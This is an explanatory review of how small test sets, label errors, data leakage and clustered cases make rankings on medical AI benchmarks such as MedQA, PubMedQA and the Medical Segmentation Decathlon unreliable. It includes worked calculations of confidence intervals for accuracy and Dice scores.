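# Dataset size and quality problems in medical AI benchmarks, and how they distort model comparisons

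## How medical benchmarks are built and used to compare models

A medical AI benchmark is a shared dataset with a task and a scoring rule. For example, the dataset might be several hundred chest X-rays, each labelled with a diagnosis, and the score might be the number of diagnoses a model gets right. Research groups run their models on the same cases, publish the scores, and treat the model with the highest score as the best so far. These rankings can influence which methods researchers build on. *The Medical Segmentation Decathlon* (Antonelli, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) reports that after a program called nnU-Net won a 2018 competition in outlining organs and tumours, nine of the ten challenge winners in 2020 built on it. But flaws in a dataset make its rankings less trustworthy, and medical datasets are often small and hard to label.

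### From cases to a score

Benchmark makers collect cases and give each one a reference label, the answer that counts as correct. They then divide the cases into training, validation and test sets. Developers fit a model on the training set, use the validation set for choices such as when to stop training, and keep the test set for the final score. This division is called the split, or the official split if the makers release it with the data.

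The Kermany collection of children's chest X-rays, a widely used public dataset, has an official split of 5,216 training images, 16 validation images and 624 test images, all labelled normal or pneumonia. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) evaluated nine image models on it. Sixteen validation images were too few for tuning, so they set aside 770 images from the training pool, using a patient-disjoint split, in which no patient has images in more than one part. They removed only exact duplicates from the test images, which left 618. Each model gave every test image a probability of pneumonia, and the team summarised those probabilities in a few figures, of which readers tend to remember one.

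Researchers usually skip the training step for large language models, which produce text in reply to text. They prompt a finished model with each test question and grade the reply. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Medmarks* with 61 models and 30 medical benchmarks. Even multiple-choice grading took some care, because a simple grader marked correct answers wrong when they weren't in the requested format. Other language models graded the open-ended tasks. To get a single ranking, the team computed the share of rival models that each model beat on each benchmark, counting a tie as half a win, and then averaged these shares. The average weights each benchmark by the logarithm of its size, so one with 10,000 questions counts twice as much as one with 100. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on the tasks with checkable answers and eighth on the open-ended ones.

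### What the models have to do

In classification, a model assigns each case to one of a fixed set of categories, such as normal or pneumonia. In segmentation, it outlines a structure in an image, which doctors need for planning radiotherapy, among other things. About 70% of biomedical image analysis competitions involve segmentation, according to Antonelli and colleagues. Their own competition, the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, has ten tasks. In one, the model outlines the left atrium, a chamber of the heart, on an MRI scan.

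Medical question-answering benchmarks often take the form of an exam. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) compiled the benchmark MedQA from real and mock medical licensing exams. One question describes a 27-year-old man with pain on urination, white blood cells in the urine, a negative urine culture and a recent unprotected sexual encounter. The answer options are lupus and the bacteria that cause chlamydia, tuberculosis and syphilis, and the answer marked correct is chlamydia.

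Other text benchmarks are less like exams. *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra et al., 2019) gives a model the abstract of a research article without its conclusion and has it answer the article's question with yes, no or maybe. *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin et al., 2024) tests whether a model can work out a clinical score or measurement from a patient's notes. For laboratory values, physical measurements and drug doses, it accepts any answer within 5% of the reference. *ACI-BENCH* (Yim, Fu et al., 2023) provides conversations between doctors and patients, from which the model writes the note for the medical record.

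### How the scores work

Accuracy is the share of cases a model answers correctly. It misleads when one class dominates. On the Kermany test set, for example, answering "pneumonia" every time gives an accuracy of 62.5%. Accuracy can also rank models in the wrong order. If 10 of 100 patients have a disease, a model that calls everyone healthy has an accuracy of 90%. A second model that finds 8 of the 10 sick patients and clears 72 of the 90 healthy ones has an accuracy of only 80%, so it ranks lower even though the first model finds no sick patients. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the share of correct answers in each class. The first model then gets (0% + 100%) / 2 = 50%, and the second gets (80% + 80%) / 2 = 80%.

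Both measures need a threshold, the probability above which the model's output counts as "sick". AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't need one. It is the probability that the model gives a random sick patient a higher score than a random healthy one. Suppose two sick patients get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The sick patient has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

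A model can rank patients well but classify them poorly because its threshold is badly set. In tests by Vangala and colleagues, the image model ViT-B/16 detected 99.6% of pneumonia cases but correctly classified only 62.6% of normal X-rays, so its balanced accuracy was 0.811 despite an AUROC of 0.974. Another model, ResNet-50, had a balanced accuracy of 0.828 and an AUROC of 0.949. The ranking of the two models therefore depends on the metric, and gaps of this size may not be meaningful.

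For segmentation the usual measure is the Dice score, the overlap between the predicted and the reference outline:

Dice = 2 × (points in both outlines) / (points in prediction + points in reference)

If the reference covers 100 points, the prediction 80, and 72 lie in both, the Dice score is 144/180 = 0.8. Perfect agreement gives 1 and no overlap gives 0. The same error lowers the score more for a small structure. A prediction that misses 10 points and is otherwise perfect scores 0.95 on a structure of 100 points but 0.67 on one of 20. Partly for this reason, scores from different tasks are hard to compare. Across the 19 teams in the Decathlon, the median Dice score ranged from 0.16 for colon cancer to 0.94 for the liver and the spleen. The final ranking did not simply follow the median either. In the first phase, the second-place team had a median of 0.77 and the third-place team 0.78.

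### Comparing trained models and comparing training methods

A hospital choosing between two finished programs needs to know which one will make fewer mistakes on new patients, regardless of how they were developed. A researcher with a new way of training models instead wants to know whether it tends to produce better models than the old one, including when other people apply it to other training data.

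Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, put the difference formally. For a trained model g, the quantity of interest is the expected error on a new case,

R(g) = E[ℓ(g(X), Y)],

where X is the case, Y the correct answer and ℓ the penalty for the model's output. For a training method F it is the average of that quantity over everything that could have gone differently in training,

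R(F) = E[R(F(D, ξ))],

where D is a random training set of a given size and ξ stands for the random choices inside the procedure, such as the starting values of the model's parameters. Tuning counts as part of the method, provided it uses nothing outside the training data.

In an invented example, five training runs with method A yield models whose true accuracies are 78%, 80%, 82%, 84% and 86%, an average of 82%, while method B yields 83% every time. A paper that trains each method once may happen to get A's 86% model and find it three points ahead. That difference would be real for those two models, but B is the better method on average. Eve and colleagues accordingly separate two sources of variation in a score. Evaluation noise comes from the limited number of test cases and affects comparisons of both models and methods. Training instability, the variation in a model's true performance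 from one training run to the next, matters when the claim is about the method.

The Decathlon compared methods, whereas most language-model leaderboards compare trained models. Its organisers wanted to know whether a method that did well on seven known tasks would also do well on three unseen ones after retraining. nnU-Net provided further evidence on this question over the next two years, when it competed in 53 more segmentation tasks and won 33.

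### Common benchmarks and their sizes

The size of a benchmark's test set matters for a score, but people often quote the benchmark's total size instead. The test set size is sometimes hard to find. *A large annotated medical image dataset* (Simpson, Antonelli and colleagues, 2019) describes the Decathlon's 2,633 scans and gives the total for each task, including 30 for the heart. The organisers keep the test labels hidden and score submissions on an online platform (*Auto-nnU-Net*, 2025). *VoxTell* (2025) lists 20 labelled heart scans, so the other 10 must be the test set. The same subtraction gives 20 test scans for the spleen and 64 for colon cancer. For the hippocampus, *FDNet* gives the test set size directly as 131 scans.

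The remaining entries in the table come from four papers. *MedMNIST v2* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) shrinks the images in 18 biomedical datasets to the same small size. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) gives the full size of MedCalc-Bench. *MedMCQA* (2022) introduced a large set of Indian exam questions, and *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) lists the size of its test set.

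| Benchmark | Total size | Test set | Source of reference labels | Split | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (English part) | 12,723 questions | 1,273 | Real and mock licensing exams | Random, by question | Jin and colleagues |
| MedMCQA | about 194,000 questions | about 6,100 | Medical entrance exams | By exam | *MedMCQA*; *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* |
| PubMedQA (expert-labelled part) | 1,000 questions | 500 | Two annotators with medical training | Random | Jin and colleagues |
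| MedCalc-Bench (first version) | 11,100 questions | 1,047 | Test set: values mostly extracted by GPT-4 and corrected by clinicians, then fixed formulas | Separate test set, at most about 20 notes per calculator | Khandekar and colleagues; Ye and colleagues |
| ACI-Bench | 207 visits | three sets of 40 | Automatic notes, checked and rewritten by experts | Random, stratified by type of visit | Yim and colleagues |
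| Medical Segmentation Decathlon | 2,633 scans in ten tasks | 10 (heart), 20 (spleen), 64 (colon), 131 (hippocampus) | Expert outlines, some with semi-automatic tools | Official, test labels hidden | Simpson and colleagues; *VoxTell*; *FDNet* |
| MedMNIST v2 | 718,067 images in 18 datasets | 156 to 47,280 | Mostly the original datasets | Official where one exists, otherwise random | Yang and colleagues |
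| BreastMNIST (part of MedMNIST v2) | 780 ultrasound images | 156 | Original dataset, three classes merged into two | Random | Yang and colleagues |
| ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 images of 30,805 patients | 22,433 in the MedMNIST version | Text mining | Official, according to MedMNIST v2 | Yang and colleagues |
| Kermany chest X-rays | 5,856 images | 624 | Supplied with the dataset | Official | Vangala and colleagues |

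PubMedQA's size is perhaps the easiest to misread. It has 1,000 expert-labelled questions, 61,200 unlabelled ones and 211,300 automatically generated ones, but a score is normally calculated from only 500 questions. A result on one of ACI-Bench's three test sets is calculated from 40 visits.

Secondary lists add to the confusion about dataset sizes. Warner and colleagues list 210 evaluated cases and 114 training cases for ACI-Bench, although the whole dataset has 207. For MedMCQA, they used 4,180 questions, not 6,100. These and their 182,822 training questions add up to almost exactly the 187,000 that *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* counts as development data. So it seems that two MedMCQA scores can come from entirely different questions.

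### Why medical data are scarce

Privacy is one reason public medical datasets are small. Before a hospital shares scans, it has to remove everything that identifies the patient. This is slow and expensive, and Simpson and colleagues point out that mistakes can lead to fines or criminal prosecution. Conversations are even harder to collect because clinics don't routinely record them. For ACI-Bench, medical experts wrote some of the dialogues, and a doctor and a volunteer acted out others. With 207 visits, it was the largest public collection of full visits with notes when it was released. Yim and colleagues' survey of similar data lists a private collection of 802,000 real visits at the company Nuance.

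Unlike everyday photographs, medical cases often need an expert to label them. Outlining a liver tumour takes a radiologist, and computing a risk score may require a physician to read through a chart and exercise judgement. Datasets labelled entirely by physicians therefore tend to stay small, as Ye and colleagues note, and this has pushed benchmark makers towards using language models for part of the work.

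Some diseases are so rare that a hospital may see only five patients a year and need twenty years to gather a hundred cases. Suitable patient notes can be hard to find even for popular medical calculators. To build MedCalc-Bench, Khandekar and colleagues searched more than 180,000 public patient notes for material suited to 55 such calculators and found at least one usable note for only 34 of them. For the other 21, they used invented notes, either generated from templates or written by clinicians.

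Three kinds of flaw can distort a comparison between models. The test set may have too few cases, so that chance affects the ranking. The data split may cause problems, either because a different split of the same data would have given a different result or because information about the test cases leaks into training or model selection. Some reference labels may also be wrong, in which case a model loses points for correct answers and gains them for mistakes.

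## What surveys of medical datasets have found

Several research groups have searched for such flaws across dozens of datasets or hundreds of studies. The earlier surveys mostly covered published studies, while those from 2025 and 2026 covered the benchmarks themselves.

### Study size and validation

A 2022 review of machine learning in medical imaging compiled 478 studies on diagnosing Alzheimer's disease by computer, taken from six earlier systematic reviews. The number of patients per study had grown over the years, and the largest datasets had more than a thousand. But studies with more patients tended to report lower accuracy. Larger datasets did not improve predictions of whether a patient with early symptoms would get worse or stay stable, which is the question that matters most to doctors.

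Chance can make small studies report higher accuracy than large ones. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70%. On 50 test patients it will score 76% or higher more than one time in five, but on 1,000 patients it almost never will. If researchers mainly publish good results, published small studies will overstate accuracy. Large studies also tend to include a more varied group of patients, closer to what a clinic sees, which may lower their reported accuracy. The relation between size and accuracy doesn't show how much each explanation contributes. The reviewers did find that, among large studies, later ones reported better accuracy.

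The same review has more direct evidence on rankings, from eight medical imaging competitions on the platform Kaggle. Entrants get a score on one test set during the competition and a final score on another. The review measured noise by the spread of the differences between the two scores, and compared it with the gap between the winner and an entry at the top-10% mark (tenth place among 100 entrants). In five competitions the noise was larger than the gap. In a sixth, on outlining collapsed lungs, scores dropped on the final test set by more than the gap, which suggests that entrants had tuned their models to the first test set. Only two winners, in detecting signs of COVID-19 and in outlining nerves, led the top-10% entry by more than the noise. Eight competitions are a small sample, but they are a fairer test than most published comparisons because the organisers kept the final test set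 hidden.

Other reviews are more critical, but their findings are harder to connect to model rankings, because a model can be unfit for clinical use for many reasons and still be better than competing models. For example, a 2021 review of 62 published studies on machine learning for COVID-19 imaging found none with potential for clinical use.

The journal version of *Systematic Reviews of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Kolasa, Admassu and colleagues, 2023) covers 220 reviews published between January 2010 and March 2023, which describe 10,462 algorithms. Internal validation, which uses data from the same source as the training data, appeared in 53% of cases, and external validation, which uses data from elsewhere, appeared in less than 1%. These figures probably understate how often researchers validated their algorithms, because a review of reviews misses whatever the original reviews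 left out. For example, only 56% of the reviews gave any accuracy figures, although accuracy is one of the most common results in the field.

### Labels, shortcuts and missing patient information

Researchers often discover a dataset's flaws years after its release, and people who download it may never hear of them. CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, came out without a datasheet, a document that describes how a dataset was created and its limits. Some of its creators later published one, but the original dataset doesn't link to it. *In the Picture* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to argue for a living review, which researchers keep updating. The paper's first database links 16 datasets of chest X-rays and skin lesions to 24 later additions, such as new annotations, derived datasets and evidence of shortcuts.

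A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the benchmark without being a sign of the disease. For example, some X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show a chest drain used to treat it. A model can learn to recognise the drain, and it will then do well on test images from the same collection but worse on untreated patients. On the original test set, it may well beat a model that relies on the lung itself. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues list similar findings for rulers in photographs of skin lesions, markers that reveal where X-rays were taken, and the position of patients with COVID-19.

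Labels can be wrong for several reasons. Programs that extract diagnoses from radiology reports make mistakes. For example, if a radiologist doesn't repeat a known finding in the report on a follow-up scan, the program may label the image as healthy. Experts also disagree with each other. They draw similar outlines for large organs such as the liver but differ more on small structures such as lung nodules. The word "opacity", common in chest X-ray reports, has different meanings in different countries.

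Many datasets also lack basic information about patients. None of the four public fetal ultrasound datasets that Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues discuss includes demographic data. Among US brain MRI studies from 2010 to 2020, 77% reported sex, 10% race and 4% ethnicity. Without this information, no one can check whether one model's lead over another holds for women as well as men.

The living review can't show how common any of these flaws is. It grew out of a year of webinars and a workshop with about 50 researchers, and the database covers only two fields. A dataset with no recorded flaws may have had fewer people looking at it. The review also has no procedure yet for checking the accuracy of new contributions.

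### Missing safeguards in language-model benchmarks

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) applied MedCheck, their checklist of 46 criteria, to 56 medical benchmarks for language models. A language model read each benchmark's paper and documentation and proposed a score of 0 (not met), 1 (partially met) or 2 (fully met) for each criterion. Three language-technology researchers with experience in clinical informatics then reviewed and adjusted the scores, settling disagreements by discussion.

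The worst data-quality result was for contamination, the form of leakage in which a language model has already seen the test questions during training. Of the 56 benchmarks, 49 (88%) failed to address it. Benchmark makers can guard against contamination by adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that marks the file for exclusion from training data, or by using only material that appeared after a model's training data ends. Of the same 56 benchmarks, 31 (55%) had no clear data audit or expert review, and 37 (66%) had data that weren't diverse or representative enough.

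The 88% is the share of benchmarks without adequate precautions against contamination, not the share whose questions have ended up in training data. Contamination changes the order of models only if it affects them unequally. A model can overtake better ones if it alone gains three points from having seen the questions, but the ranking stays the same if every model gains three points. The checklist can't distinguish these cases because it assesses the benchmark, not the models.

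The scores also depend on what benchmark makers documented. Chen and colleagues used only public material, so a team that had doctors check every answer but didn't mention it could fail the item on expert review. They acknowledge this limit and that the scoring remains partly subjective. The three researchers started from a score proposed by a language model, which may have biased them towards it.

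### Conflicting labels and overlap in drug-discovery data

The most detailed survey covers data for drug discovery, where models predict properties of molecules, such as whether they are toxic or how fast the liver clears them. Schuh, Daniluk and Sieber (2026), in *Auditing widely used biomolecular benchmarks reveals systematic data inconsistencies*, ran an automated audit on 51 benchmark configurations. These cover fewer than 51 datasets, because eleven are splits of just three datasets and one dataset, FreeSolv, appears in two collections.

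The program converted each molecule to a standard written form, then searched for molecules that appeared both in the test set and in the training or validation set. For classification, it recorded a label conflict when the same molecule had different labels. For numerical predictions, it flagged values that differed by at least three standard deviations.

Most of the datasets had some overlap, but the highest rate was only 4.95%, in a dataset on clearance by liver cells. The highest rate of severe label conflicts was 0.74%, in the toxicity dataset ClinTox. Some of the flagged cases weren't errors. In data on whether a drug binds to a protein, the same drug can bind to one protein and not to another, so the program finds conflicts if it compares only the drugs. When Schuh and colleagues counted exact pairs of drug and protein, the highest overlap was 0.174%, or 85 pairs.

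They then tested how such flaws affect scores by deliberately adding them to 41 datasets and retraining the models. In the most extreme setting, adding as many copies with contradictory labels as there were training cases lowered AUROC by 0.317 on average, and adding the whole test set to the training data raised it by 0.177. These results show the direction of each effect, but the real datasets are far less flawed.

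In a second experiment, which is more informative about rankings, Schuh and colleagues took six trained models for each of 28 datasets and scored the same predictions on different selections of the test molecules. When they kept only molecules that had passed the audit, the original leader stayed first in 23 of the 28 datasets. When they raised the share of molecules identical or very similar to training molecules, the leader had less than a 50% chance of staying first in 15 datasets. That number rose to 20 when these molecules made up three quarters of the selection.

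Selections with more conflicting labels were possible for only 14 datasets, and in 12 of those the leader was more likely to lose first place than to keep it. To compare whole rankings, the team used Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Kendall's rank correlation is 1 when the ranking doesn't change. With more conflicting labels, it averaged 0.33, which for six models means that about 10 of the 15 pairs kept their order and 5 reversed, since (10 − 5) / 15 = 0.33. But random selections of the same size also gave unstable rankings, so some of the reshuffling comes from scoring on few molecules, whatever their labels.

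### Which flaws recur

Leakage, or a lack of protection against it, is the problem reported most often. Examples include the overlap in drug-discovery data and the 49 language-model benchmarks. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) reports that Kapoor and Narayanan found 294 papers in 17 scientific fields whose results leakage had invalidated, and that their list has since grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. The list includes only known cases, so it can't be used to estimate how common leakage is.

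Label problems recur in every type of data, but no single figure covers them all. The rate of label conflicts in drug-discovery data probably understates the errors, because a conflict requires two entries for the same molecule, so a wrong label on a molecule that appears once goes unnoticed. The answers in the 55% of language-model benchmarks without a clear audit or review may or may not be correct.

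Most evidence of weak statistics comes from medical imaging. Besides the Kaggle competitions, the 2022 review also cites a survey in which only 6% of segmentation competitions used a statistical test. The percentages reported here can't meaningfully be averaged, because one is a share of competitions, another of benchmarks and a third of molecules.

Schuh and colleagues chose popular datasets, which together have more than 10,000 citations. Their results are therefore relevant to many published rankings, but they may not hold for the average dataset. Popular datasets are older, so people have had more time to find errors in them, while obscure ones may have been made with less care.

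### When a flaw changes the result

How much leakage changes a model's score depends on the type of leakage. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* measured the effects of different types on 2,047 datasets, most of them from outside the medical benchmarks discussed here. Some types changed AUROC by less than 0.005, while leakage that let models memorise cases raised it by more than 0.07 in extreme settings. A checklist that marks both as equally serious therefore leaves out a more than tenfold difference in their effect on AUROC.

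*From benchmark to user* examined an AI system for oral health screening and found duplicate images across the training, validation and test sets. Removing the duplicates did not detectably change the overall score, although the experiment had limited power to detect a change. Errors in the labels and evaluation software changed the reported results.

In the second study, *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, cleaning the tissue image data raised the scores. The study describes a public archive containing 28 identical images with contradictory labels, so no model could match every label. After the researchers removed these images and the redundant copies, and kept near-duplicates together when splitting the data, AUROC rose from 89.4% to 90.9% for standard training and from 90.6% to 92.1% for a competing method called SICA. Both gained 1.5 points, so SICA's lead stayed at 1.2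 points. The gains were smaller than the reported spread of the cleaned results, which was 5.7 points for standard training and 3.2 for SICA.

### What benchmark makers and users do about it

Some audits lead to repairs of the benchmark. *MassSpecGym in the Wild* (2026) examined 34 papers that used MassSpecGym, a dataset for identifying molecules from their mass spectra. Of these, 26 used it as a benchmark and eight only as a source of data. The audit resulted in version 1.5, which has standard code for the metrics and automated checks for new leaderboard entries.

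Benchmark makers can dispute whether a flagged case is a flaw. A chemist who wants to improve a known drug needs predictions for close relatives of molecules already tested, so similar molecules in the training and test data may suit that purpose. Schuh and colleagues accept this and call their criteria "diagnostic indicators rather than automatic judgements of benchmark invalidity". But such similarity would undermine a claim that a model works on new kinds of molecules.

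Repairing a dataset can cause confusion if users can't tell which version they have. Therapeutics Data Commons, which supplied 22 of the 51 configurations in the drug-discovery audit, has no fixed releases or version numbers, according to *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting*. The auditors could not exactly reproduce leaderboard results even for models with complete descriptions. They suspect that the data had changed, in which case some models on the same leaderboard may have been tested on different data.

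Of the 56 medical benchmarks in the MedCheck survey, 45 had no clear maintenance plan and 35 had no public channel for feedback, so a user who finds a wrong answer may have nowhere to report it.

Other researchers may overlook a flaw even after it has been published. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) gives an example involving pathology models that answer questions about scanned tissue slides. The developers of one such model, SlideChat, acknowledged an overlap with the WSI-VQA test set and reported a score on a filtered version. The developers of at least four later models, including WSI-LLaVA and CPath-Omni, used the unfiltered test set and presented their scores as external validation without mentioning the overlap.

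## How precise a score from a small test set can be

A model that answers 425 of 500 test questions correctly has an accuracy of 85%. On another 500 questions of the same kind, it might get 412 or 436 right. This evaluation noise is easier to calculate than a small benchmark's other flaws because, if the questions are independent, it depends only on the number of questions and the model's accuracy.

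### The standard error of an accuracy

Let p be the model's true accuracy, the share it would get right in an unlimited supply of similar cases. Count a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so that the average is p. A correct answer then lies 1 − p above the average and a wrong one lies p below it. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the average, is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

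The variances of independent cases add up, so the number of correct answers among n cases has a variance of np(1 − p). Accuracy is that number divided by n, and dividing by n divides the variance by n². This leaves p(1 − p)/n, and its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured and the true accuracy:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The true accuracy p is unknown, so the measured accuracy is used to estimate the standard error. For a measured accuracy of 85% on 500 cases, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15/500) = 0.016, or 1.6 points. In a large test set, the measured accuracy falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy about 95% of the time. The 95% confidence interval is therefore 85% plus or minus 3.1 points, from 81.9% to 88.1%.

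Narrowing the interval to 1 point either way takes about 4,900 cases (1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.01²). That is nearly ten times as many cases for an interval a third as wide, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n. The table applies the formula to some common benchmarks at two hypothetical accuracies.

| Benchmark | Test cases | Interval at 85% accuracy | Interval at 95% accuracy |
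|---|---|---|---|
| BreastMNIST | 156 | ± 5.6 points | ± 3.4 points |
| PubMedQA | 500 | ± 3.1 | ± 1.9 |
| Kermany chest X-rays | 624 | ± 2.8 | ± 1.7 |
| MedCalc-Bench | 1,047 | ± 2.2 | ± 1.3 |
| MedQA | 1,273 | ± 2.0 | ± 1.2 |
| MedMCQA | about 6,100 | ± 0.9 | ± 0.5 |

These intervals are for one trained model and don't include training instability.

### Why an outlined image counts for more

The mean Dice score has a similar formula. Each scan gets its own Dice score, and if σ is the standard deviation of these scores across the test set, the standard error of their mean is

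SE = σ/√n.

Accuracy is the special case in which every score is 0 or 1, so that σ = √(p(1 − p)).

El Jurdi, Varoquaux and Colliot (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Performance Estimates in Brain MRI Segmentation*, measured σ for nnU-Net on two of the Decathlon's tasks. On the front part of the hippocampus, its mean Dice score was 89.7 (out of 100) over 110 scans, with a σ of 2.8. The standard error is 2.8/√110 = 0.27, so the interval is half a point either way. The swelling around brain tumours was harder to outline, with a mean of 80.3 and a σ of 11.9, so even with 334 scans the interval was 1.3 points either way.

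An interval of 1 point either way would take about 30 scans for the hippocampus and about 540 for the tumours, compared with 4,900 cases for a classifier with 85% accuracy. Outlines need fewer images because their scores vary less from one image to the next. A classifier is either right or wrong about each image, so each image contributes one bit of information, as El Jurdi and colleagues put it. An outline can be right or wrong at every point, and the Dice score combines all these points into one score per image before the scores are averaged. At an accuracy of 85%, the standard deviation of the right-or-wrong scores is 36 points, three times that of the Dice scores for the tumours and 13 times that for the hippocampus.

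A scan with a million points provides less evidence about a model's accuracy than a million separate cases would. The points share a patient, a scanner and often a single lesion, so the model tends to get many of them wrong together. If the errors were independent, the Dice score would hardly differ from one patient to the next.

The advantage also depends on the metric. The Hausdorff distance measures how far apart two outlines are where they disagree most, and the team used a common version that ignores the most extreme 5% of distances. For the same hippocampus outlines, the full width of the interval was 15% of the mean for this distance, compared with 1.2% for Dice. One likely reason is that the distance depends on the points with nearly the largest errors, so the many well-placed points in an image do little to reduce its variability.

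In 133 papers on 3D segmentation that three journals published in 2022, the median test set had 25 scans. A test set that size would give a confidence interval of about 1.1 points either way for a task as uniform as segmenting the hippocampus, and about 4.7 points for one like segmenting the tumours. Only 11 of the 133 papers gave a confidence interval or a standard error.

### Rare diseases

The n in these formulas is the number of cases that affect the score, which may be much smaller than the test set. Sensitivity, the share of sick patients a model detects, depends only on the sick patients. Suppose 50 of 500 patients are sick and the model detects 40 of them. Its sensitivity is 80%, give or take about 11 points. If it also correctly classifies 80% of the 450 healthy patients, the interval for that figure is 3.7 points either way.

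Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, and its standard error is half the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors:

½ × √(0.057² + 0.019²) = 0.030

The interval is 5.8 points either way. Because the disease is rare, the 500 patients give no more precision than 180 would if half of them were sick.

The smaller class also limits precision on the Kermany X-rays, where only about 230 test images are normal. Vangala and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 0.811 for ViT-B/16, and that score therefore has an interval of about 3 points either way. ResNet-50 scored only 1.7 points higher. Testing whether that lead is real requires comparing the two models' results on the same images, because a single model's interval doesn't measure the difference between them.

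### Several images from one patient

Suppose 500 images come from 100 patients, with five images each. If the model is always right or always wrong about all five, the extra images add no information. At 85% accuracy the interval is then 7 points either way, as for 100 cases, and not the 3.1 points that the formula gives for 500. Usually the truth lies somewhere in between. With m images per patient and a correlation of ρ between the model's results on two images of the same patient, the effective number of cases is

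n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

For ρ = 0.5, the 500 images are worth about 167 independent ones, and the interval is 5.4 points either way.

Large X-ray collections often have many images per patient. The official test set of ChestX-ray14 has 25,596 images from 2,797 patients, about nine each. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of ignoring this. They randomly reassigned the recorded race among chest X-ray patients, so that the groups differed only by chance, and then tested whether models performed differently between groups. A sound test at the 5% level would give a false positive about 5% of the time. When they compared the models' false positive rates (the share of images without a finding that a model flags anyway), they wrongly found a difference between groups 5% of the time if they resampled whole patients and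 52% of the time if they treated every image as independent. For AUROC, the figures were 6% and 13%.

The experiment compared groups of patients rather than models, but the mistake affects any standard error calculated from image counts. In the models' real results, chance differences in the false positive rate were typically 2.1 times as large as expected from the number of images. Because precision grows with the square root of sample size, fewer than a quarter as many independent images would have given the same precision. The factor for AUROC was only 1.18, so no single correction works for every metric.

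Ignoring the grouping of related cases can cause larger errors when the groups are larger. In *Beyond Point Estimates*, Hong, Lim and Bae (2026) simulated test sets of 50 to 200 groups, each with 100 to 300 strongly correlated observations. When all observations in a group were equally correlated, 95% intervals that ignored the grouping often contained the true value only 20% to 40% of the time, and adding more groups did not help. When the correlation was weaker between observations further apart, the intervals contained the true value more often, but mostly still less than 95% of the time. In real smartphone sensor data from 25 people, the standard error of an activity-recognition score was 0.020, five times the 0.004 that results from treating all recordings as independent. Few medical image datasets have hundreds of images per patient, so ignoring the grouping will usually cause a smaller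 error there.

The bootstrap can solve this problem if it resamples patients rather than individual cases. In the ordinary bootstrap, a researcher draws cases at random from the test set, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new set is as large as the original. The researcher repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the resulting scores as the interval. *ObGynLongBench* (2026), a benchmark of clinical decisions from patients' long-term records, draws whole patients and keeps all the cases of each one, which is the right variant when a patient contributes several cases.

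Text benchmarks can have related cases even if every patient appears only once. MedCalc-Bench has up to about 20 notes for each calculator, and a model that has learned a formula wrongly may fail on all of them. The 2.2 points in the table above could therefore understate the uncertainty.

### How wide the intervals in published papers are

*Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) examined all 730 papers from the 2023 MICCAI conference, a leading meeting on medical image analysis, and found 221 about segmentation. More than half of these gave no measure of variability and only one gave a confidence interval, yet 83% claimed to outperform the state of the art. Classification papers seem to do somewhat better. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI* (2025) found that, among papers from the same conference that reported any uncertainty, 12% of those on classification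 and 1% of those on segmentation gave confidence intervals.

To find out how wide the missing intervals would have been, Christodoulou and colleagues needed σ, which most papers had left out. They estimated it from the mean Dice score. A model with a mean near 100 can't have many poor scores, so its σ has to be small, while a middling mean leaves room for a wide spread. The team fitted a curve to 189 pairs of means and standard deviations from the Decathlon:

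log(σ) = 2.0310 + 0.0726 × mean − 0.0008 × mean²

For a mean of 80, this gives a σ of about 15 points. The team then checked its estimates against actual scores from 56 earlier MICCAI challenges, which covered 213 methods and 124 tasks. For test sets of more than 20 cases, the median difference between the estimated and actual interval widths was 0.0024 on a 0-to-1 scale.

Of the 221 papers, 77 gave enough information for the calculation and had a suitable validation procedure. The median width of the interval around the best model's score was 0.03, and the widest was 0.31. The best model's median lead over the second-best was 0.01. In 65% of the papers, the second-best model's mean score fell within the best model's interval.

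Comparing 0.03 with 0.01 makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because 0.03 is the full width of the interval. The interval extends 0.015 to either side, about one and a half times the median lead. An overlap also doesn't prove that a lead is due to chance. Both models are usually tested on the same scans, and if both perform poorly on the same ones, the difference between their scores can be estimated more precisely than either score. The evidence better supports the paper's own conclusion that the uncertainty in a reported mean is often larger than the improvement it is supposed to demonstrate.

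The curve is also less reliable for a single paper than for a large group of papers. For the hippocampus outlines of El Jurdi and colleagues, with a mean of 89.7, it predicts a σ of about 8, but the measured value was 2.8, even though the hippocampus was one of the ten tasks used to fit the curve. Allowing for rounding in the published coefficients, the prediction would still be above 5. For the tumour outlines, the prediction is about 15 and the measured value 11.9, a gap that rounding could explain. The curve averages over tasks, so it will overstate the uncertainty for organs that look much the same in every patient and understate it for others. The good median result on the 56 challenges suggests that these errors partly cancel out, so the typical width of 0.03 is more believable than the width for any one paper.

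### Which interval methods work on small test sets

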